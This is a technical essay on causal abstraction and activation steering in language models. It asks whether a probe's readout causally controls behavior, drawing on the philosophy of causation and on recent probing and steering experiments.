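Suppose an activation state h has three entries and the vocabulary has two tokens. The first token's logit is 10/3 times the first entry of h divided by the norm of h, and the second token's logit is always 0. At h = (3, 4, 0), the norm is 5 and the logits are (2, 0), so the first token has a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. The states (3, 9.54, 0), (3, 0, −9.54) and (3, 4, 8.66) all have a norm of 10 and the same first entry. They differ greatly in their other two entries, but each gives logits of (1, 0) and a first-token probability of 0.73.

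The norm therefore has a determinate effect on confidence, provided that the edits stay within the directions the output weights ignore. Other states with a norm of 10 give different results. Scaling the whole state up to (6, 8, 0) leaves the probability at 0.88, because the normalization cancels the scaling, while moving it to (10, 0, 0) raises the probability to 0.97. The effect also depends on the outcome measured. Edits within the ignored directions change the model's confidence but not its top choice, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order.

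Researchers have found neurons in GPT-2 and several other language models that seem to regulate confidence in about this way. These *entropy neurons* have large output weights but write mostly to directions that barely affect the logits, so they act mainly through the normalization. The match with the idealized example is only approximate. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 entries in h, so its output weights may not map any direction exactly to zero. An edit several layers earlier also passes through the layers in between, which may respond to u directly.

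### Exact transformations

The examples so far concern one statistic and one behavior. To say when a whole coarse model is a correct causal description of a detailed one, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, defined an *exact transformation*. It has three ingredients:

- a list of permitted interventions on the detailed model;
- a function τ that computes the coarse variables from the detailed ones, as g computes S from h;
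- a function ω that specifies which coarse intervention each detailed intervention counts as.

One can predict the coarse result of a detailed intervention i by carrying out i in the detailed model and applying τ to the outcome, or by translating i into ω(i) and carrying that out in the coarse model. The transformation is exact if both methods give the same probability distribution for every permitted i.

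Under this definition, if two edits both count as do(S = 4), the coarse model makes the same prediction for both, so the detailed model has to give the same distribution for both. Exactness therefore implies that S has a determinate effect on all the other coarse variables, as long as the edits are on the list. Total cholesterol fails this requirement because a diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL both count as raising the total. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations in general may come from applying an inexact transformation.

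The list also includes the intervention that does nothing, so the coarse model must be right about natural runs as well as edited ones. The map ω must also preserve order. If one intervention does everything another does and also sets further variables, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way. Without this requirement, ω could map doing nothing to an intervention that sets a variable. In one of the paper's examples, X₂ always equals −X₁ in the untouched system, so their sum is always zero, and a badly chosen ω maps doing nothing to setting the sum to zero.

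The average of one layer's values can have a determinate effect on the average of the next layer's. Suppose the values in one layer, W₁ to Wₙ, determine those in the next through a matrix of weights plus noise, and the permitted interventions set all the values in a layer at once. Replacing each layer with its average is exact if every column of the matrix has the same sum, which means that every Wⱼ has the same total effect on the next layer. For example, let Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂ and Z₂ = 2W₁, so that both columns sum to 3. Raising W₁ by 2 changes (Z₁, Z₂) by (2, 4), and raising W₂ by 2 changes it by (6, 0). Either way, the average of the Ws rises by 1 and the average of the Zs rises by 3. But Z₁ rises by 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the average of the Ws has no determinate effect on Z₁.

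The result depends on which interventions are allowed. If a researcher fixes W₁ and lets W₂ vary, the average still varies, so the researcher hasn't set it to any value. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of their examples would remain exact if they allowed more interventions.

### Causal classes

One can also define the variable by its effects. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, put two detailed states in the same *causal class* if setting the system to either one gives the same probability distribution over outcomes. These classes are the values of a coarse variable, so all states that realize a given value have the same effect by construction. Intervening on the variable means setting the system to any state in the chosen class.

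S has a determinate effect exactly when all the permitted states with the same value of S belong to one class. In the linear example, each class is a line in the plane on which 3h₁ − h₂ is constant, while the states with a given value of S lie on a line on which h₁ + h₂ is constant. Every line of one kind crosses every line of the other, so each value of S includes states from every class.

Chalupka and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated neuroscience experiment. An image with a horizontal bar made a population of neurons produce a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and an image with a vertical bar made it produce a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The images therefore fell into four causal classes, depending on whether they contained only a horizontal bar, only a vertical bar, both or neither. The researchers generated 10,000 noisy images, estimated the distribution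 of responses to each, and grouped the images by these distributions. This recovered the four classes, even though a second group of neurons produced a conspicuous rhythm half the time, regardless of the image.

They then asked when a coarser variable could serve as a cause. "Contains a vertical bar" has an unambiguous effect on the rhythm, because the probability of the rhythm is 0.8 whether or not there is also a horizontal bar. Its effect on the pulse is ambiguous. Adding a vertical bar to a blank image leaves the probability of a pulse at 0, but an image with both bars gives a probability of 0.8. The researchers note that in almost all possible systems, no variable coarser than the causal classes has unambiguous effects. When one does, as here, it is a strong sign of independent physical mechanisms. Similarly, the determinate effect in the normalization layer had a specific structural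 cause.

Observational data can reduce the number of experiments needed. Apart from exceptional cases of measure zero, detailed states with the same distribution of outcomes in observational data also have the same effects under intervention. So it is usually enough to test one state from each observational group and merge the groups whose effects match. But a readout such as a probe can assign the same value to states from different groups. If the model refuses 90% of the time in one such state and 20% of the time in another, both need testing.

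### Constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that exact transformations are too easy to find, because the researcher chooses both the permitted interventions and how to translate them. In one example, X₁ determines X₂ in the first model, and the two variables are independent in the second. The permitted interventions set only X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second. X₁ and X₂ are therefore equal after every permitted intervention on either model, so each model qualifies as an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between the variables. Similarly, an edit that changed a readout and separately changed whatever controls the behavior would make the readout appear to control the behavior.

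They solve this by letting τ determine ω. A detailed intervention counts as setting S to s only if τ maps the states the intervention leaves possible onto exactly the coarse states in which S = s. A *strong* abstraction must also include every detailed intervention that qualifies, and these must cover every possible intervention on the coarse model. A *constructive* abstraction is a strong abstraction in which the detailed variables fall into separate groups, each of which determines one coarse variable. One further group may contain variables the coarse model ignores.

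Unlike with an exact transformation, researchers can't leave out inconvenient realizations. This is a high standard, but some coarse variables meet it easily. Beckers and Halpern describe an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where the coarse model records only the number of votes for a proposal in each group and whether it passed. One group can cast exactly 20 votes in favor in more than 570 million ways, which all have the same effect on the result because each vote counts equally.

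The definition doesn't directly apply to a typical readout, because w·h depends on all the entries of h rather than on a separate group of them. Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to neural networks by allowing a reversible change of coordinates before applying the definition. After a rotation that makes w one of the axes, S is a single coordinate, and the coarse model can omit the other 4,095.

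This makes S a proper variable, but the result depends on the other coordinates. In the linear example, a researcher can describe the state by S together with h₂, with h₁, or with the difference h₁ − h₂. All three descriptions are reversible, and they give three equations for the same behavior:

- y = 3S − 4h₂
- y = −S + 4h₁
- y = S + 2(h₁ − h₂)

Each equation correctly predicts the result if the input determines the second coordinate and the researcher edits only S. But raising S by 1 changes y by 3, −1 or 1, depending on the equation. Changing coordinates therefore removes the ambiguity only by specifying an edit for each value of S. A rotation gives the third equation, which corresponds to the edit along w, but the definition does not require a rotation.

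In practice, Geiger and colleagues define the correspondence between the network and the coarse model through *interchange interventions*, which copy values from a run on another input, as patching does. If no input produces a setting of a group of coordinates, that setting has no coarse value and is not a permitted realization. This limit is sensible for an explanation of natural runs. But it applies to each group separately, so combining a copied value with the rest of the original run may still create a state that no input produces.

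### Estimating agreement by sampling

A large network will rarely meet any of these definitions exactly, so researchers need a way to measure how close it comes. According to Geiger and colleagues, an approximate version requires choosing a measure of how different two outcomes are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way to combine the results, such as the mean or the maximum. The most common score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the coarse model give the same output.

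*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proposes a score called the Causal Abstraction Error. The researcher draws a value of S, then draws a random detailed state that has that value. They run the coarse model with the value and the detailed model with the state, and measure the difference between the outcomes. The score is the average difference over many draws. A second version draws the detailed state first and then computes S from it. Both versions give zero for a perfect abstraction, but they can give different scores to an imperfect one because they sample the values of S with different frequencies.

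The score also includes a test of the variables that the coarse model leaves out. On some draws, the researcher adds noise to these variables and checks whether the outcome changes. All three equations above would fail this test. In the first, for example, raising h₂ by 1 while holding S fixed lowers y by 4, so a coarse model containing only S and y omits a variable that affects y.

The paper compared more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and a microprocessor, for which the correct coarse description was already known. In six further experiments designed to contain subtle errors, the Causal Abstraction Error detected all six, but only four without the test of ignored variables. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two. A coarse model can therefore have a high interchange score and still contain any of several kinds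 of mistake.

About 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect a wrong description of most of the systems, but rare errors take more. In one test, a program that ranks the tokens in a sequence was compiled into the weights of a transformer and compared with a coarse model that was wrong only when the first token was the smallest. With a sequence of length ℓ, this happens in a fraction 1/ℓ of cases, and detecting the error with 95% reliability took about 2.5ℓ interventions. In general, finding an error that affects a fraction p of the draws takes on the order of 1/p draws, regardless of the network's size. A low error also can't rule out a badly chosen statistic, because a complicated enough g could compute the behavior itself.

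### Why a score holds only for the edits sampled

The fraction p depends on the distribution of the draws, so the same description can get very different scores. Asiaee tested this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, making several reduced versions that cut the second hidden layer from 512 units to 256. In each test, Asiaee ran a reduced version on two images, copied each of the 256 values from the second run into the first with probability q, and made the corresponding change in the original network. The score is the proportion of tests in which both networks predicted the same digit.

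| Method of reduction | Score at p = 0.1 | Score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units using learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keep random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A test copies about 26 values at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5. The best reduced network agrees with the original 99% of the time under the milder edits and 69% under the more severe ones, so a researcher who tried only one kind would report a figure that is correct only for that kind. In a separate analysis at p = 0.5, the score also depended on the measure of disagreement. It was 0.674 when it counted differing predictions and 0.578 when it compared the predicted probabilities.

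Better statistics can't remove this dependence. Asiaee's method can establish with 95% confidence, after only 64 tests, that the best score at p = 0.1 is above 0.90, but the conclusion applies only to p = 0.1. The method also lets researchers search for failures during testing. Searching normally biases the average because it oversamples edits that looked likely to fail. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the edit's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the search distribution. Researchers can then find problems faster while the score still describes the original population of edits.

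The linear case suggests that adding random vectors perpendicular to w, the obvious way to sample realizations for a readout, would be a weak test. Suppose again that w and c have a cosine similarity of 0.9 in 4,096 dimensions, and that we add to an edit along w a perpendicular component of the same length in a random direction. A random direction in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the remainder r, so the added component typically changes the effect on y by less than 1%. Even in a thousand draws, the largest change would almost certainly be below 4%. But a perpendicular component of the same length that points along r changes the effect by 48%.

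Unlike random noise, the differences between two natural states with the same readout reflect differences between the prompts, such as topic, tone or grammar, and the later layers have learned to respond to many of these. Such differences could easily have a large component along r. To test whether the readout has a determinate effect across natural runs, it would therefore be better to draw realizations from states that real prompts produce than to add noise, even large noise with many samples.

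## Experiments in which edits with the same readout change behavior differently

A direct test of premise 1 would use two different edits to bring one probe's readout to the same value on the same prompts, then compare the model's behavior. Researchers who compare directions have mostly matched the edits on other properties, such as their length or how much they disturb unrelated text. Their results are still relevant to premise 1, and several papers report enough figures to estimate what a comparison at equal readouts would have found.

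### Three directions for one feature

In the birth-year experiment, Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a direction: an ordinary least-squares probe, a *ridge* probe (least squares plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weight vector), and DAS. They fitted about a dozen ridge probes with different values of λ and kept the one whose edits worked best.

They ran the same comparison on a four-layer toy transformer that other researchers had trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor has to track a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Since the process is known, one can calculate what the network should predict for any belief. The edits shifted each probe's readout to a chosen belief.

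In the table, probe loss is the squared error in decoding the feature, and intervention loss is the squared difference between the edited network's output and the correct output for the feature's new value. Variance is how much ordinary activations vary along the direction.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
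| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the most accurate probe gives the worst edits. On Llama, the least-squares edit moves its readout to the other person's value but leaves the loss no lower than with no edit, while edits with the ridge probe and DAS roughly halve it. The typical error (the square root of the loss) falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction gives only partial control.

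### Why least squares favors low-variance directions

Describe each activation state by its components along the dataset's principal directions, which are perpendicular and uncorrelated with one another, and measure everything from its mean. The weight on each direction can then be found separately. If zⱼ is the component of state j along one direction and fⱼ is the person's birth year, ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimizes

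Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = covariance(z, f) / (variance(z) + λ/n),

where n is the number of prompts. Least squares is the case λ = 0, where the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

A direction unrelated to birth year will still have a small covariance with it in any finite sample. This chance covariance is typically about σ_z σ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

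For example, suppose n = 8,000 and σ_f = 1. One direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real connection to birth year, while another has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with it. Least squares gives the first a typical weight of 1.1 and the second a weight of 0.25. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best on Llama, the weights shrink to about 0.00009 and 0.19. Llama has many directions like the first, since 3,976 of its 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

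The ridge probe gave little weight to Llama's top principal direction, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the direction it learned, so variance alone does not determine the probe's direction.

On Llama, the usual check for overfitting would have caught the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the new ones, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed. But on the toy transformer, the least-squares probe decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, and edits along its direction still did nothing. Accuracy on new data therefore doesn't show that an edit along the probe's direction will work.

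These experiments matched the target value of each readout but not the size of the edits. Two people typically differ along a direction by the square root of twice the variance, so a typical swap on Llama moves the state by 0.2 along the least-squares direction, 2.8 along the ridge direction and 4.1 along the DAS direction. The least-squares probe puts large weights on components that barely vary, so a tiny movement is enough to change its readout completely. Its edits may therefore have failed partly because they were so small. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on the 100 principal directions with the largest least-squares weights and found no combination that affected the predicted decade. This makes it less likely that there was a better direction among their combinations, but those 100 directions held only 35% of the probe's squared weight.

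### Rival probes and premise 1

Each edit in the table moves its own probe's readout. The experiment therefore compares two different summary statistics that predict birth year, the least-squares readout and the ridge readout. It shows that "the birth-year readout controls the predicted decade" can be true of one accurate probe and false of another. Premise 1, by contrast, is about different ways of realizing the same value of one readout.

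The angles allow a rough estimate for that case too. The DAS and least-squares directions are 84.7° apart, so moving the state by 1 along the DAS direction changes its projection onto the least-squares direction by cos 84.7°, or about 0.09. An edit of length 2.2 along the DAS direction would therefore change the least-squares readout as much as a typical least-squares swap of length 0.2. A typical DAS swap is about twice as long as this DAS edit and clearly affects the predicted decade, so the shorter edit should have some effect too. The two edits would change the least-squares readout equally, but only the DAS edit would change the behavior. Emneby and colleagues did not run this comparison, but their figures make it likely that premise 1 fails for the least-squares probe.

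### Reading a feature and varying with it

Regularization removes one cause of bad edits, but even a perfect probe may not point in the direction activations move when the feature changes. Suppose a state has two entries, h₁ = t + u and h₂ = u, where t is how truthful a text is and u is something unrelated, such as its length. The best probe for t is w = (1, −1), the *reading direction*, because h₁ − h₂ = t. But when only t increases, the state moves along (1, 0), the *variation direction*. The probe subtracts h₂ to cancel u, although h₂ alone contains no information about truthfulness.

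There are now two natural ways to raise the readout by 1. One adds (0.5, −0.5), along the reading direction, and the other adds (1, 0), along the variation direction. Their effects depend on what the later layers compute:

| Behavior | Effect of adding (0.5, −0.5) | Effect of adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| h₁ + h₂ | 0 | 1 |

The edits agree only in the first row, where the later layers meet the linear condition by weighting the entries as the probe does. The variation edit produces the state that a more truthful text of the same length would produce. The reading edit produces the state of a text with t higher by 1 and u lower by 0.5.

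Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

Here Δμ is the difference in means between the two classes (such as true and false answers), Σ is the covariance of states within a class, and I is the identity matrix. With a small λ, the formula corrects for variation within each class, as a good probe must. With a large λ, it approaches the direction of Δμ. If u has variance 1 in the two-entry example, the direction is proportional to (1 + λ, −1), which is (2, −1) at λ = 1 and (11, −1) at λ = 10, and it approaches the direction of (1, 0) as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, which is 1 in this example.

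### Steering at a fixed disturbance

Sadeghi and Becker tested 14 directions from this family in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The features were truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and sentiment, using restaurant and business reviews. They measured how much each edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral, unrelated sentences, and compared the directions' effects at the same small amount of change, so that a direction couldn't appear more effective just because its edit was stronger.

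In all six combinations of model and feature, the best probe was at λ = τ or 3τ, and the best steering direction was between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the difference in means. The best probes gave a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference in means. But for steering toward truthful answers, the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means. In a repeat of the test at ten depths in each model, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations.

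The size of the gap is less consistent. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means (99–111% of its effect), and an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the difference in means. This was partly because the probe used whole reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same text for both, the direction at λ = τ had only 22–54% of the effect of the difference in means, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models. For truthfulness in Gemma, the same control had the opposite effect. Removing an instruction from the prompt cut the effect of the difference in means by two thirds, and the direction at λ = τ then steered better than the difference in means. The best steering direction was still closer to the difference in means than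 the best probe was.

Two edits that cause equal disturbance can move a readout by different amounts. At λ = τ, the probe's direction had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the difference in means, and the disturbance limit allowed an edit along the probe's direction to be 1.3–1.5 times as long as one along the difference in means. The probe edit therefore moved the probe's readout roughly three to six times as far as the difference-in-means edit did, but it had a smaller effect on behavior in the main truthfulness test. If the effects of small edits are proportional to their length, shortening the probe edit until both edits moved the readout equally would leave it with less than a quarter of the other edit's effect. This is an estimate from published ranges, but the gap is too large for rounding to matter much.

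Sadeghi and Becker also predicted each direction's effect by assuming that only its component along the difference in means changes behavior. The predictions followed the measured curves closely (correlations of 0.91–1.00). But for sentiment in Qwen, one intermediate direction had 1.51 times the effect of the difference in means, rather than the predicted 1.19, so components perpendicular to the difference in means must sometimes affect behavior too.

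### Edits of equal length

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, compared edits of equal length. They had models begin each step of an answer with a heading such as "### Code" or "### Reasoning", and edited the state at the "###" token, just before the model chose what to do next. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated the two kinds of heading perfectly. The model made 1.235 tool calls per math question when steered along the probe's direction and 0.235 when steered along the difference in means. The unedited model made 3.53 calls per question in the paper's main math test.

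Among all edits of a given length, the one along the probe's direction w changes the readout w·h the most. The two edits had the same length, so the difference in means moved the readout no more than the probe edit did, yet it had a much larger effect on tool use. Shrinking the probe edit until the readouts matched would presumably have widened this gap.

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov et al., 2026) compared more methods on a different task, making a model answer in a chosen language regardless of the question's language. The benchmark has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is, and is high only when both are high. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in means scored 84.5 on average, a linear probe's direction scored 48.6, and linear discriminant analysis (the covariance-corrected direction that Sadeghi and Becker's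 family approaches at small λ) scored 23.6. Yet linear probes identified the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward.

This comparison matched neither readouts nor disturbance. The researchers chose the best layer and strength separately for each method. They also computed the difference in means from 10 million tokens per language but trained the probe on 100,000 examples per class. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to another result from the benchmark. They say that differences in layers and selection make it impossible to isolate the cause of the gap.

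On Llama, the difference in means and the probe happened to use the same layer and edit length, so the argument about equal lengths applies to this pair, although their training data still differed. The probe's answers were about as relevant as those of the difference in means (85.2 against 85.5), but only 34% were in the right language, compared with 84%. The probe's edits therefore mostly failed to change the language, rather than damaging the answers. The results varied widely between languages, so testing only English would have been misleading about the probe. The two directions scored almost the same for English (95.7 and 95.9), but for Greek the probe scored 9.0 and the difference in means 88.4.

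### Different edits and a single probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, come closer to premise 1 because they kept one probe fixed and varied the edit. The probe read layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to determine whether a statement was true, while the model was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation state as a sum of a few *features*, each a fixed direction multiplied by a strength that depends on the input. They removed 16 features at a time and recorded the relative change in the probe's readout and how often the answer flipped.

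| Features removed | Change in readout | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the readout | 0.399 | 17.6% |
| High on both the probe and gradient rankings | 0.049 | 12.1% |
| Directions closest to the probe's | 0.164 | 6.1% |
| Largest gradient of the answer | 0.055 | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.8% |

Removing the features closest to the probe's direction changed the readout more than three times as much as removing those high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Both edits removed the same number of features, but the first removed 13.9% of the state's norm and the second 5.7%. One reason the first flipped fewer answers is that closeness to the probe's direction doesn't reflect how strongly a feature is active. Choosing features by their contribution to the readout flipped the most answers, so the probe did contain useful information about what to edit.

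The second and fourth rows of the table nearly compare two edits at equal readouts. The edits changed the readout by an average of 0.049 and 0.055, and flipped 12.1% and 5.4% of answers, respectively. But these changes are averages, and the two edits may have moved the readout in opposite directions. Direction matters because, in one set of 800 statements, the unedited model answered "True" 710 times, so an edit toward "False" had many more answers to flip. The difference in flip rates therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that edits with the same readout change behavior differently.

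Matching the readout on each prompt would remove this doubt, and it is easy to do. For any direction d with w·d ≠ 0, adding αd with

α = (s − b − w·h)/(w·d)

brings the readout w·h + b to exactly s. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, already adjust the strength of each edit so that a probe's estimated probability reaches 0.9999 or 0.0001. They almost always reach the target, but they note that this does not guarantee good text. Running the same procedure with the probe's own direction, the difference in means and several other vectors, at a moderate value of s, would test premise 1 directly.

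### Different vectors with the same effect

Conversely, many different edits can produce the same behavior. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is normal. Adding a small edit αv to h changes the model's logits by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the entries of h. If some nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have approximately the same effect. The same holds for any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many such vectors. Successful steering with v therefore can't show that v is the only direction that represents, say, honesty.

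The argument needs a nonzero v₀, and exact equivalence across prompts requires the same v₀ to work for all of them, even though J changes with the prompt. A large vocabulary gives J many more rows than columns, so there may be no nonzero v₀ that works exactly even for one prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that many directions have a negligible effect in practice. They found that activations in Llama-3.1-8B vary appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But an edit along a direction in which natural activations vary little could still have a large effect. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions with little variation are the same as those with negligible effect.

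They also tested the claim on behavior. For formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, they built a steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts and compared adding v with adding v plus a random perpendicular vector, using automatic classifiers to score the text. Across ten random vectors, the average difference in score between the two edits was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. Vectors from a second method, which takes the direction of greatest variance across the same prompts, gave similar scores. The largest difference was about 0.25 standard deviations, even though one pair of vectors had a cosine of −0.54.

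This evidence is limited because a small difference between two edits can also mean that neither changed the trait much, or that the classifier was insensitive. Random perpendicular vectors are also a weak test, as in the linear case. In another test with different sets of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to noisy classifiers.

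The results for the logits themselves are less favorable. When the perpendicular vector was as long as v, adding it in Qwen moved the logits about as far as steering had (for formality, a distance of 40.9 against 43.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that adding the perpendicular vector moved them only about 0.7 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But geometry alone predicts this ratio. If v has length L, adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the edited state by L, while replacing v with a nearly perpendicular vector of length L moves it by √2 L, and 1/√2 is 0.71. The Qwen ratios of 0.67–0.73 are what we would expect if the perpendicular vectors were no more inert than any others. In Llama the ratios were 0.47–0.68, which is some evidence that the added vectors mattered less.

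The logical point holds despite these problems. In the earlier linear example, with readout S = h₁ + h₂ and behavior y = 3h₁ − h₂, adding (1, 3) has no effect on y but raises S by 4. The edits (2, 0), (3, 3) and (1, −3) all raise y by 6, but they change S by 2, 6 and −2. Someone who observed only the behavior could not tell whether S had risen or fallen. So even if many edits have the same effect on behavior, that doesn't mean they work by changing S.

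It does not support premise 1 either. Premise 1 requires that changes perpendicular to w make no difference, but Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the steering vector in directions perpendicular to v and did not measure any probe's readout. If only about 60 directions affect the logits, as they claim, fixing a readout fixes the state along at most one of them. Two states with the same readout could still differ along at least 59 others and produce different logits. A particular behavior may depend on only one of the 60, but then premise 1 would hold for that behavior only if the probe's direction matched it.

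A readout can also fail to reveal an edit that changes behavior. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied *function vectors*, which cause a model to perform a task such as naming the category that a word belongs to. The readout was the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to an intermediate state to see which tokens it favors. Adding the vectors could make the model perform the task even where the logit lens did not reveal the answer.

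## Telling a realization from a side effect

Premise 2 requires that no side effect of the edit accounts for the change in behavior. For a summary statistic, it is hard to say what a side effect would be, because every edit that changes S also changes h, and the later layers compute with h. Read literally, the conditions for an ideal intervention would disqualify every edit of a summary statistic.

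### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Michael Baumgartner used this observation to argue that, on Woodward's original definitions, mental states cannot cause actions. Take a decision M, the brain state P that realizes it, and the action A that follows. M *supervenes* on P, which means that M cannot change unless P changes. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, reasons roughly as follows:

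1. M causes A only if some possible intervention on M would change A.
2. An intervention on M must not affect A by a path that bypasses M, and it must be statistically independent of any cause of A on such a path.
3. P causes A through a chain of physical events that does not include M.
4. Anything that changes M also changes P.
5. So anything that changes M also affects A by a path that bypasses M, and therefore does not count as an intervention on M.
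6. No intervention on M is possible, so M does not cause A.

Leaving P out of the causal model doesn't help, because the second step covers every cause of A, whether or not the researcher included it. Baumgartner wanted to show that Woodward's definitions conflict with the common view that mental properties depend on physical ones, differ from them, and still have physical effects. He was not trying to show that minds are powerless.

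The argument works equally well if we replace M with S, P with h, and A with a model's behavior. It would then show that no readout, norm or average ever causes anything, even when S = h₁ + h₂ and the behavior is 5h₁ + 5h₂, where every realization of a given value of S has exactly the same effect.

### Exempting the realizer

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, which a journal published in 2015, replied that such arguments are mistaken about what a researcher should hold fixed. He amended the definition of an intervention on X with respect to Y by adding exceptions for X's *supervenience base*, the finer variables that determine X:

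- Every path from the intervention to Y must go through X **or through X's supervenience base**.
- The intervention must be statistically independent of every cause of Y on a path that bypasses X, **unless that cause is in X's supervenience base**.

A test of whether X causes Y also no longer has to hold the base fixed. Woodward appeals to ordinary practice, where nobody would test total cholesterol while holding both HDL and LDL fixed, or test a drug by trying to vary it while keeping its chemistry the same. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), he adds that an intervention on a coarse variable also changes its realizer, so the realizer is not a confounder.

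Baumgartner had two main objections. The first is that total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, so the example can't show that a brain state doesn't confound a test of a mental state that is supposed to be more than the sum of its parts. The second is that the amended definition settles a question that no experiment could settle. Every possible intervention has the same result whether M and P both cause A or only P does. Telling the two cases apart would require changing M while holding P fixed, which is impossible. Woodward answers that if no manipulation could reveal a difference, the two cases are the same causal structure drawn in two ways.

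Neither objection matters much for a readout. Researchers define S from h, just as doctors define total cholesterol from its parts, and nobody thinks that w·h has causal powers beyond those of h. Baumgartner himself accepts that HDL and LDL cannot confound a test of their total. Gebharter (2024) examines another assumption of the argument, that supervenience is strict, but this holds by definition for a readout because S = g(h).

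The exemption causes a different problem here. If all of h is exempt, every edit to h counts as free of side effects, because it can affect the behavior only through h. A steering vector that slightly raises a politeness readout and also makes the model answer in French would qualify as a clean intervention on politeness. Premise 2 would then be trivially true, and the argument would depend entirely on premise 1.

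### Wholes and parts

Blanchard (2023), in *The causal efficacy of composites*, shows that the same choice causes trouble for any object made of parts. If an intervention on a gun must hold the state of every particle in it fixed, nobody can intervene on whether the gun fires, so its firing never counts as a cause of anyone's death. If the parts may vary, some wholes wrongly count as causes. Suppose a court convicts only when all three judges vote to convict. The first judge gets nervous whenever she votes to convict, but she never learns the verdict. Some ways of changing the verdict change her vote, and with it her nervousness. Woodward's amended definition therefore counts the verdict as a cause of her nervousness, although only her own vote causes it.

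A readout that sums three entries of h has the same problem when the behavior depends on only one of them. Some edits that raise the sum change the behavior, which makes the sum look like the cause.

Blanchard considers several ways out:

- Thomas Polger and colleagues judge an intervention only against the variables in the chosen model. A model that contains just the verdict and the nervousness leaves out the votes, so the verdict still comes out as a cause.
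- Lei Zhong has the researcher hold each candidate cause fixed while varying the other. This gives the right answer for the judge, because changing the verdict while her vote stays the same does not affect her nerves. But it excludes the gun again, since fixing all the particles fixes whether it fires.
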